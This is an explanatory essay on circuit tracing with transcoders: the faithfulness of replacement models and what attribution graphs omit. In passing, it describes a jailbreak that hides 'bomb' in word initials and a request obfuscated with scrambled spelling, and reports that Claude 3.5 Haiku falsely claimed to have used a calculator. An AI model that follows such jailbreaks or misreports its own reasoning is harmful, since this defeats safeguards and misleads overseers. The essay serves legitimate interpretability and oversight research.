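Researchers read pruned graphs, so the scores for unpruned ones describe something larger than what they read. To measure what pruning loses, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors and calculate the scores again. They give the results for a graph of one acronym prompt at four settings:

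| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The most influential nodes account for most of the completeness score. The first 27 give a score of 0.58, the next 28 add 0.12, and the last 99 in the table add only 0.04. This makes pruning worthwhile. The researchers say the usual tenfold cut in nodes reduces completeness by only 20%. Hanna and colleagues use the same default of 80% in their open-source tool.

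The 55-node graph has less than a quarter as many nodes to read as the 236-node graph, but it fails to account for 30% of the input, compared with 13% for the larger graph. Like the scores for the telephone prompt, these figures come from a single graph.

The joint report calculates scores after pruning by adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, before taking absolute values. Removed features with opposite contributions can therefore largely cancel out in the score. For example, if pruning removes two features at the same layer and position that contribute 2 and −1.5 to a node, the error node's contribution grows by only 0.5.

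They also tested whether it is better to train a transcoder with very few active features or to train one with more and prune the graph afterwards. Relying entirely on sparse training or entirely on pruning gave worse replacement scores than using some of each. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### The final diagram has no score

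Readers usually see a diagram of perhaps a dozen supernodes (groups of features), such as the one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Researchers choose these groups from the pruned graph and leave out the rest. Ameisen and colleagues write that they "intentionally do not measure the sufficiency of these subgraphs", because the diagrams often omit features that are necessary but "boring".

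This choice is reasonable for a diagram meant to show an interesting mechanism, because a low score would partly reflect the omission of dull features and would not mean that the mechanism was wrong. As a result, though, nobody has measured how much of the computation the published explanations account for. All the scores above are for the graphs from which researchers drew the diagrams.

The toy graph shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the output's 0.75 from features is now split between F (0.50) and another feature, G (0.25), and that both take 0.8 of their input from the token. The replacement score is still 0.60. If a researcher leaves G out of the diagram because it only indicates that the text is a question, the remaining diagram accounts for $0.50 \times 0.8 = 0.40$.

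*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses Neuronpedia's versions of both scores, which make this kind of calculation and give credit only to features that someone has placed in a group. Such a score would still not distinguish unimportant omissions from important ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest separating them by studying families of similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on every prompt in the family. On addition problems, that would remove the features for "this is a maths problem" and keep those that depend on the numbers. They leave this to future work, along with measuring how much and what kind of information a diagram loses.

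## Does the replacement model work the way the original model does?

The completeness and replacement scores describe the local replacement model, so a graph could score perfectly on both even if the original model reached the same answer by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model's steps match the original's. They measure it by changing something inside both models and comparing how each responds.

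### Why a perfect imitation can mislead

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original MLP layers and give different results on other text. Ameisen and colleagues hope to make this less likely by training on a broad range of text and requiring the transcoder to match the output of every MLP layer, not only the model's final output. But neither of their training losses rewards faithfulness, so they have to check for it afterwards.

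Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a very small example of how a transcoder can go wrong. The "model" takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It can do this with two neurons per number, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists found these same units. Olah then made one particular list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs it whole:

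$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original model doesn't treat $p$ specially, so this feature describes a mechanism that doesn't exist. It appeared because the sparsity loss penalises active features, and handling $p$ the original way takes three of them, one for each number, while the memorised version takes one.

The transcoder can be wrong on lists similar to $p$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On $p$, the first three numbers add up to 3, so the feature has an activity of 1 and the output is correct. On the list (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, ...), they add up to only 1.5, so the feature stays off. In Olah's experiment, the features for the three separate numbers had also shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. If they don't respond to this list either, the transcoder returns zeros where the original returns 0.5 three times. Such a list almost never occurs in training,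 so the mistake hardly affects the average error.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder must match each layer's output, which limits how far its computation can differ from the original model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have identical memory contents after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. The constraint is looser for a cross-layer transcoder, because its features can write to a late layer without passing through the steps in between.

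### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence in the graph predicts its effect in the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity alone.

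They then looked at pairs of features, comparing the earlier one's influence on the later one with how much the later one's activity changed when they switched off the earlier one. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if pairs with more influence always showed bigger effects, and about 0 if influence and effect were unrelated.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter. But it compares only the ranking of absolute values, so it does not show whether the graph is right about which features promote or suppress others, or about the sizes of those effects. It also includes pairs with direct edges, which this kind of experiment confirms almost automatically. The result may also depend on the procedure. The researchers held each change fixed over a three-layer range, which they describe as an arbitrary choice. *Transformer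 Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested previously published circuits and found that small, reasonable-looking differences in the method of removing components often led to very different faithfulness scores.

A more demanding test compares the two models' whole internal state. The researchers made the same change at one token in 18L and in its local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen in both. They either added a random direction or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or changed an earlier feature, which they consider closest to what happens on real text. At each later layer, they subtracted the unchanged run from the changed one to isolate the effect of the change, then compared that effect across the two models.

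The recorded errors in the local replacement model stay the same after a change, although the part of the original computation they stand for may respond to it.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If $u$ is the effect in the original and $v$ the effect in the replacement, and both have the same length, the error follows from the cosine:

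$$\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{\|u\|^2} = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) = 2 - 1.6 = 0.4$$

We would therefore expect these two averages if the replacement model responded with about the right strength but in a somewhat wrong direction.

The agreement got worse with every further layer. Directions drifted gradually, but the errors in size grew to a level the researchers call catastrophic. They suspect this happens because the local replacement model uses recorded normalisation denominators. Suppose a change doubles the length of the residual stream. The original model then divides it by a number about twice as large before the next layer, which cancels most of the growth. The replacement model still divides by the old number, so the next layer receives an input that is too strong and may produce an even stronger output.

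Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they had done better on match rate, reconstruction error and graph scores. Someone who chose a transcoder by those measures could end up with a slightly less faithful one. The reason is unknown, but one possibility, suggested by Olah's example, is that a transcoder with more features has more room to store special cases.

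### What steering experiments can confirm

The decline over many layers seems to conflict with the case studies, where changing a group of features usually had the expected effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that several factors contribute. One clear difference is that the case studies are a much less demanding test. They check only a handful of connections, typically by changing a whole supernode at once and seeing whether other supernodes and the answer move in the expected direction. A pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges, and each one implies a prediction about how much one feature affects another.

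Only the indirect effects are informative, and constrained patching makes them harder to interpret. Suppose the researchers fix the MLP outputs from layer 1 to layer 5, and suppressing one feature weakens another that reads at layer 3. The weakened feature cannot change the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5. The size of the indirect effect therefore depends on where the range ends, and the researchers usually report the range with the largest effect.

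The size of the changes is another weakness. The researchers suspect they needed such large changes because the experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely, which is plausible. But the model never reaches an activity of −5 times the original on ordinary text, so its response may tell us little about how it normally works.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing a last-digit feature disrupted the rest of its path and left the paths for size mostly intact, which supports this division. But it is easy to read too much into the specific answers. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make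 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against this kind of numerology.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used a stricter design in *DifFRACT*, a study of the image generator FLUX.1, which turns a text prompt into a picture over several steps. They trained per-layer transcoders on the model and built about 150 attribution graphs. They kept a graph for further study if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. In ten of their experiments, people compared pairs of images without knowing which came from the changed model, and chose from a list of answers fixed in advance. Five of the experiments had three annotators, who agreed fairly well.

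Mazur and colleagues also included comparisons that the case studies on Claude lack. They tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same number of features to change, changing those chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together with the target. This is good evidence that the graph contains causal information that can't be obtained by watching which features are active. But the annotators judged only the finished image, so the experiment does not show that the model's intermediate steps matched those in the graph.

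### Copenhagen and Denmark

The most specific doubt about faithfulness concerns the use of a cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the transcoder merged a chain of Copenhagen features from the per-layer graph. Some features in that chain also activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions.

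Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does work through a chain of similar features, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful when it merges them. They accept this risk because merging shortens the graphs and makes answers easier to trace. If a transcoder failed to learn just one feature in a chain of seven, the path breaks there and the researcher can't trace the answer any further back.

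The per-layer graph could also be wrong, since it too comes from a replacement model. One could test the disagreement between the graphs by suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers of the original model. If the two groups of features strengthen each other, Copenhagen-related activity should then fall in later layers. The cross-layer graph gives no reason to expect that drop.

In the bulk test, neither per-layer nor cross-layer transcoders were clearly more faithful to the original model. They matched the direction of its response to a change about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the error built up slightly faster over several layers, perhaps because their paths are longer.

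### The argument that the training loss rewards shortcuts

Georg Lange and colleagues claim that cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to skip steps, not just at risk of doing so. They first argued this in a LessWrong post, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, lists their paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* for 2026.

They began with a model whose mechanism they knew because they had set the weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer has four neurons:

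$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is +1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The second layer has one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only when both halves of the condition hold. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

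A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer perfectly reproduced both layers of a two-layer model on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no second-layer features. Instead, four first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. The graph therefore has two parallel one-step paths, one from the inputs to the intermediate values and one from the inputs to the answer. In the original model, the answer depends on the intermediate values, and removing the connection between the layers breaks the computation. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data found the correct second step, from the intermediate values to the answer.

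The incentive comes from the sparsity loss described earlier, which penalizes each feature according to the combined length of all its decoder vectors. If a feature has 16 decoder vectors, each of length 1, their combined length is $\sqrt{16} = 4$, whereas 16 separate features would have a total length of 16. The tanh function reduces the penalty for extra vectors further. If a feature with one decoder vector has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, a feature with 16 such vectors has a penalty of $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$, while 16 separate features have a total penalty of about 12.2. Once an early feature is active, the transcoder can use it to write the results of later steps with almost no extra penalty.

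Nobody knows the true mechanisms of real language models, so it is harder to establish whether this happens in them. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as the later ones, while in the per-layer version the numbers were similar across layers.

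They also traced graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. The contributions to the top answer were spread fairly evenly over the layers in the per-layer graphs, but came almost entirely from the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs. This fits the theory, but it also has a harmless explanation. A cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent a persistent piece of information once, at the layer where it first appears, which would move features towards the early layers even if the transcoder skipped nothing. The per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also came from different teams.

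The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a short text that comes with much free software. Gemma-2-2B has memorised it and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together they give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%.

The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 texts without such lists. Suppressing the features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph contained no counterpart to these features and connected the answer mostly to features for individual words in the first two layers.

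The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggests that it uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for this licence. The steering results favour the second account because they show that something in the model treats lists of verbs in a general way, but they don't show how much it contributes to "sell" when nobody intervenes. Lange and colleagues concede that the cross-layer graph could be right and that the per-layer transcoder may have invented the intermediate steps.

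Models trained to have very few connections have circuits that are easy to read, but these circuits may have the same problem as sparse features. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, presents evidence that the circuits researchers extract from these models do not match the models' true computations.

### Replies to the argument

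One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the toy example would be more convincing if it included inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder gives the wrong output, such as values other than +1 and −1. The commenter thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation of the first would still be wrong about the second.

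An overseer who only wants to predict the model's outputs can treat two mechanisms as interchangeable if they give the same output for every input. But if she wants to know whether the model took some consideration into account in reaching its answer, a graph that skips intermediate steps can mislead her, even when it predicts every output.

Another commenter thought the licence example might only show that this transcoder missed one feature. Lange replied that the example was meant to show this, because the loss encourages transcoders to miss features in the middle layers. One example cannot establish that the loss is the cause, since every transcoder misses some features for ordinary reasons. The team said it was working on more cases.

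The disagreement matters more because there is no easy fix. The post's preferred remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that 16 vectors incur the same penalty as 16 features. Lange and colleagues had not tried it, but a commenter who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 with such a penalty saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers, and found the training harder to tune. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. This would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

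### Training for faithfulness

Olah proposes rewarding faithfulness directly by comparing Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value model, each output depends only on the input in the same position. The memorised feature for $p$ makes each of the first three outputs depend on all of the first three inputs, so the two models' Jacobians differ even though their outputs on $p$ are identical.

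Calculating the whole table would be far too expensive for a large model. Olah instead compares how the layer and its transcoder respond to a small change in a random direction $v$, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant $K$:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|^2$$

With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three separate numbers remained slightly off. A transcoder could still lower the penalty without computing the way the original model does, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other things, which are irrelevant to the text.

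Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well the Jacobians match, using six transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3. In the late layers, the transcoders matched the original MLPs' Jacobians less well than a sparse selection of the MLPs' own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Almost all of the match came from transcoder features that closely copy single neurons. The remaining features, which a transcoder would need in order to recover computation spread over many neurons, explained only about 0.1 in most layers, which is discouraging.

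Other methods train the layers to work together. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains a transcoder at each layer to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. The training matches the final output and the internal state at each layer, and adds a "bridging" loss that feeds activity from either the original or the replacement model into the remaining layers of the other and penalises any change in the output. Each layer can run in its original or replaced form, so an 18-layer model has $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, possible mixtures. The bridging loss tests only a few of them, but it makes it harder for one replaced layer to rely on another to correct its mistakes.

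Training a replacement model on the final output alone could make it less likely to work the way the original does, because this removes one of the safeguards that Ameisen and colleagues relied on, the requirement to match the original at every layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes three tests that can check for this. Researchers can replace one MLP layer at a time, replace all of them while giving each the original model's activity, or replace all of them and let the errors build up. If the replacement computed exactly what each MLP does, the three tests would give similar results. The paper reports that VPD, a method that breaks up a model's weights instead of imitating its activity, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. It notes that part of this advantage may come from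 training VPD on the final output.

The three tests must agree if the replacement model is faithful, but their agreement does not guarantee that it is. A transcoder that had memorised a passage, as in Olah's example of the memorised $p$, could pass all three on that passage.

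## Which parts of a model's computation do the graphs leave out?

Even a replacement model that worked exactly like the original would give incomplete graphs, because the method takes part of the computation as given and shows only some of the rest. Four of the limitations Ameisen and colleagues describe can hide the step a reader is looking for. The graphs do not show why attention heads read from one word rather than another, what the error nodes contain, or why some features stayed inactive. They also often split one concept among many narrow features.

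For an overseer, the most serious omissions are attention and inactive features. Either can determine whether a model refuses a harmful request, yet neither appears in the graph or lowers its scores. Error nodes are less serious because the graph shows them, and narrow features mostly make a graph harder to read.

### Why attention looks where it does

Circuit tracing freezes attention patterns, so its graphs leave out the comparison that makes an attention head attend to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this mattered little, but they say that in many other cases it made the graphs "essentially useless".

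In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the answer itself. It shows that the model wrote the name because the name was in the text, but not why the attention heads read from "Sally" instead of "visiting". Researchers had already explained this in much smaller models, where induction heads attend to the word that followed the previous "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a regression from that work.

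Another prompt asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B and a feature active just after it, but leaves out the step that picks out 1945. In further experiments, the researchers found three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions and are crucial to the answer. They suspected that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to these features, but could not confirm this from the graph.

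The same gap affects refusals. Anthropic's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku examines a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of four words. The model spells out the word, starts to comply, and then begins a new sentence with "However" and refuses. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence promote "However". When the researchers switched these features off and kept the attention patterns frozen, the model mostly refused straight away. When they let the attention patterns change, it went on complying. An overseer who relied on the frozen version would have wrongly predicted an immediate refusal.

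### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. An attention head compares the position that is collecting information, the query, with each position it could read from, the keys. For a query position $q$ and a key position $k$, it calculates a score

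$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The head then converts its scores for all the keys into weights that add up to 1.

Kamath and colleagues write each vector as a sum of features plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Multiplying out the score then gives one term for every pair of a query-side feature $i$ and a key-side feature $j$,

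$$a_i\, a_j\,\big(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\big)$$

along with terms for the biases and errors. The terms add up exactly to the score. Suppose a feature for "a name comes next" has an activity of 2 at the query, a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activity of 3 at the key, and the product in brackets is 0.5. This pair adds 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

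They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. For each head, they calculate a "head loading", the part of the edge that the head carries:

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{T}\, W_O W_V\, v_s\big)\, A_{ts}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the source and target features, $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies, and $A_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight on the source's position.

This calculation is impractical with transcoder features, because a very large number of chains of heads can connect two features several layers apart. If each layer had 16 heads and information could also bypass them, there would be $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But edges through an MLP layer are then no longer linear, so they may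 describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt being traced.

#### What the extension found

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the text seemed to combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. A second group of heads had earlier copied over the information that "Sally" was an aunt's name, by matching features for first names at "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous word.

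The researchers had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They think that when one head stops attending to a word, heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. Experiments with frozen attention can mislead because they prevent the model from compensating as it normally would.

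On the multiple-choice question, the extension supported the earlier guess. The heads tend to read from options with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on the 1945 option. In two further tests, they also added the features to one of the wrong options.

In two yes-or-no questions about a banana's colour, one set of attention heads reads from "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The first set passes on information that activates a feature for plausible properties, and the second activates a feature for statements that don't fit together. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. One prompt led to "Yes" and the other to "No" because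 different heads carried the information. The features alone could not show this, because their inputs from "banana" were similar in both graphs.

The experiments on this case are more convincing than most. The researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of both sets of heads. The first set then attended less to "banana" and the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when these changes were moderate. Scaling the output of one such head also flipped the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums like 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had first calculated the total.

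#### What it still misses

The pairs of features explain a head's score for each position, but the attention weight on a position also depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other candidate has a score of 1. "Sally" then gets about 88% of the attention. If the other score rises to 3, the share for "Sally" falls to 50%, although the explanation of its own score is the same. The method calculates scores for the other positions, including negative terms, but a person has to search through them for the ones that matter.

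Kamath and colleagues also leave out the effect of word order. For example, if a text mentions two aunts, the model should probably read from the more recent one, but many models encode position in a way that does not appear in the residual stream.

In the multiple-choice example, the "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other words, so the researchers could not find out how the model identifies the right year. The extension explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it judged that option to be correct, which is the step that would interest an overseer most.

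Kamath and colleagues give worked examples, but no success rate to compare with the original graphs' success on a quarter of prompts. Many researchers have continued without the extension. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, from April 2026, still freezes attention and states that its edges do not account for the features' effects on attention patterns.

### Making attention itself more readable

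Another approach is to replace the attention layers with something easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLP layers. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report several preliminary attempts in *Progress on Attention*. They first trained a much wider attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate an original one. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not resolve problems with the training.

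They then trained multi-token transcoders, in which each feature carries information between words using a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. When they allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that models spread attention behaviours over several heads, much as they spread concepts over neurons. In another experiment, a single autoencoder for the heads of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, so the same behaviour may also be spread over layers. Explaining any one head on its own could therefore be misleading.

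Multi-token transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise. Autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers cannot explain them either. The team also added these autoencoders to its graphs and found them less useful than it had expected.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a replacement layer to attention, using a method called Lorsa. It reports that Lorsa gives cleaner and finer-grained versions of known behaviours, such as those of induction heads. Graphs can now include these units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that show attention units as nodes next to transcoder features. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of query and key features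 that contributed most to where it attends. The graphs cover Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. Neither page reports how much more of the computation these graphs account for, but the graphs make the missing information about attention available to anyone with a web browser.

The largest measured gain comes from changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, so that most heads have no effect on a given computation. Accounting for 90% of the attention-related influence in a graph then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. In one example, where the model had to give the opposite of "large", five heads carried the information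 from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

A reader could check five heads by hand, but checking forty would hardly be practical. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, so it would help an overseer only if developers deployed that model instead of the original. GPT-2 is also far too small and old to show whether a competitive model could still perform well after the same retraining.

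### Error nodes

Any path that reaches an error node ends there, because error nodes have no inputs. The researchers can often work around these nodes on typical prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which they could not.

A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a small program that would steal passwords, and disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active where its answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

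The transcoder probably did badly here because such text is unusual in its training data. This is a problem for oversight because people seeking harmful help from a model have good reason to write in unusual ways. A developer would learn very little from this graph about whether the refusal would hold up under a slightly different disguise.

Errors also weaken any conclusion that a model did *not* do something. In the companion paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation and suggested that the model had guessed. The researchers thought this was likely but could not rule out a calculation in the part of the computation missing from the graph.

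A better transcoder reduces the errors, but recent gains are small. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that letting the number of active features vary across layers, instead of giving every layer the same number, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008. The new transcoder's replacement score was 0.62, so the share of influence that leads back to error nodes fell from about 42% to 38%.

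Some errors don't appear as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A feature labelled "harmful request" may respond to only some harmful requests, or to some harmless ones, and this mismatch would not affect the graph's scores.

#### Decompositions without a transcoder

Researchers can avoid these errors by tracing the original model's neurons, since a graph that includes every neuron leaves nothing out. However, they must then find the few neurons that matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote a short prompt on which the model can show distress, and traced the model's activity back to a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. They then had a Claude Haiku model pick out the neurons influenced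 by this vector that seemed to relate to apology or distress.

They found such neurons, so useful units exist outside transcoders even in a fairly large model. But the filter kept only neurons that matched the expected concepts, so the result does not show how much of the behaviour these neurons explain or what the discarded ones did.

Parameter decomposition, the approach behind VPD, breaks up the model's weights instead of its activity. According to Goodfire, the components should add up to the original weights, each should carry out as simple a computation as possible, and removing any combination of the components that are unnecessary for a given text should not change the output much. In toy models, the approach has recovered mechanisms that the researchers knew in advance, including some that did not line up with single neurons, heads or layers.

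If the components add up to the whole model, the decomposition leaves out no weights and can in principle cover attention as well as MLP layers, which would be an advantage over a transcoder. People might still be unable to understand some of the components, and a component that nobody understands is as much of an obstacle to an overseer as an error node.

### Features that stayed silent

A graph shows only active features, so for Claude 3.5 Haiku it leaves out more than 99.999% of the transcoder's 30 million features at each position. Most of the omitted features are irrelevant to the prompt, but sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature that would have prevented it is inactive.

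The clearest example is how the model handles questions it cannot answer. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it cannot find a record of him. The companion paper traces this response to "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active on almost any chat message, so the model seems to treat questions as unanswerable by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to that input.

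Asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" group. Suppose the chat format adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and two features for familiar subjects each subtract 2.5. The total is −2, so if the threshold is 1, the feature is inactive. An ordinary graph leaves out inactive features, so it shows neither this feature nor the two negative edges that kept it off. The reader sees a path from Jordan to basketball, with no sign that the model first had to suppress its default refusal.

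The researchers found this mechanism by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker on the question about Jordan, and the researchers used the graph for that question to trace what was suppressing them. Experiments mostly supported this mechanism. When the researchers activated the features for known answers on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unknown names on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse, and many of the changes had to be large, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

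Features for known answers may explain some of the model's false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of these features were weakly active, perhaps because the model had information about him but not about his papers. When the researchers suppressed the features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

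This problem matters most to an overseer when a safeguard fails to activate. In the jailbreak with the hidden word, the graph could not show why the model did not refuse as soon as it wrote "bomb". The researchers looked through the features themselves and found two that might have led to a refusal, but these were active at only about 30% and 10% of the strength they reach on a plain request. The researchers suspected that the model had represented the word and the request for instructions but had not yet connected them. When they activated a feature for "make a bomb" on that word, at ten times its later strength, the model could refuse immediately, but only if the attention patterns were free to change. The missing refusal therefore seems to involve both an inactive feature and the unexplained behaviour of attention, which a standard graph leaves out.

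Comparing prompts would not help an overseer find a safeguard that a rare phrase turns off, unless she already knew the phrase.

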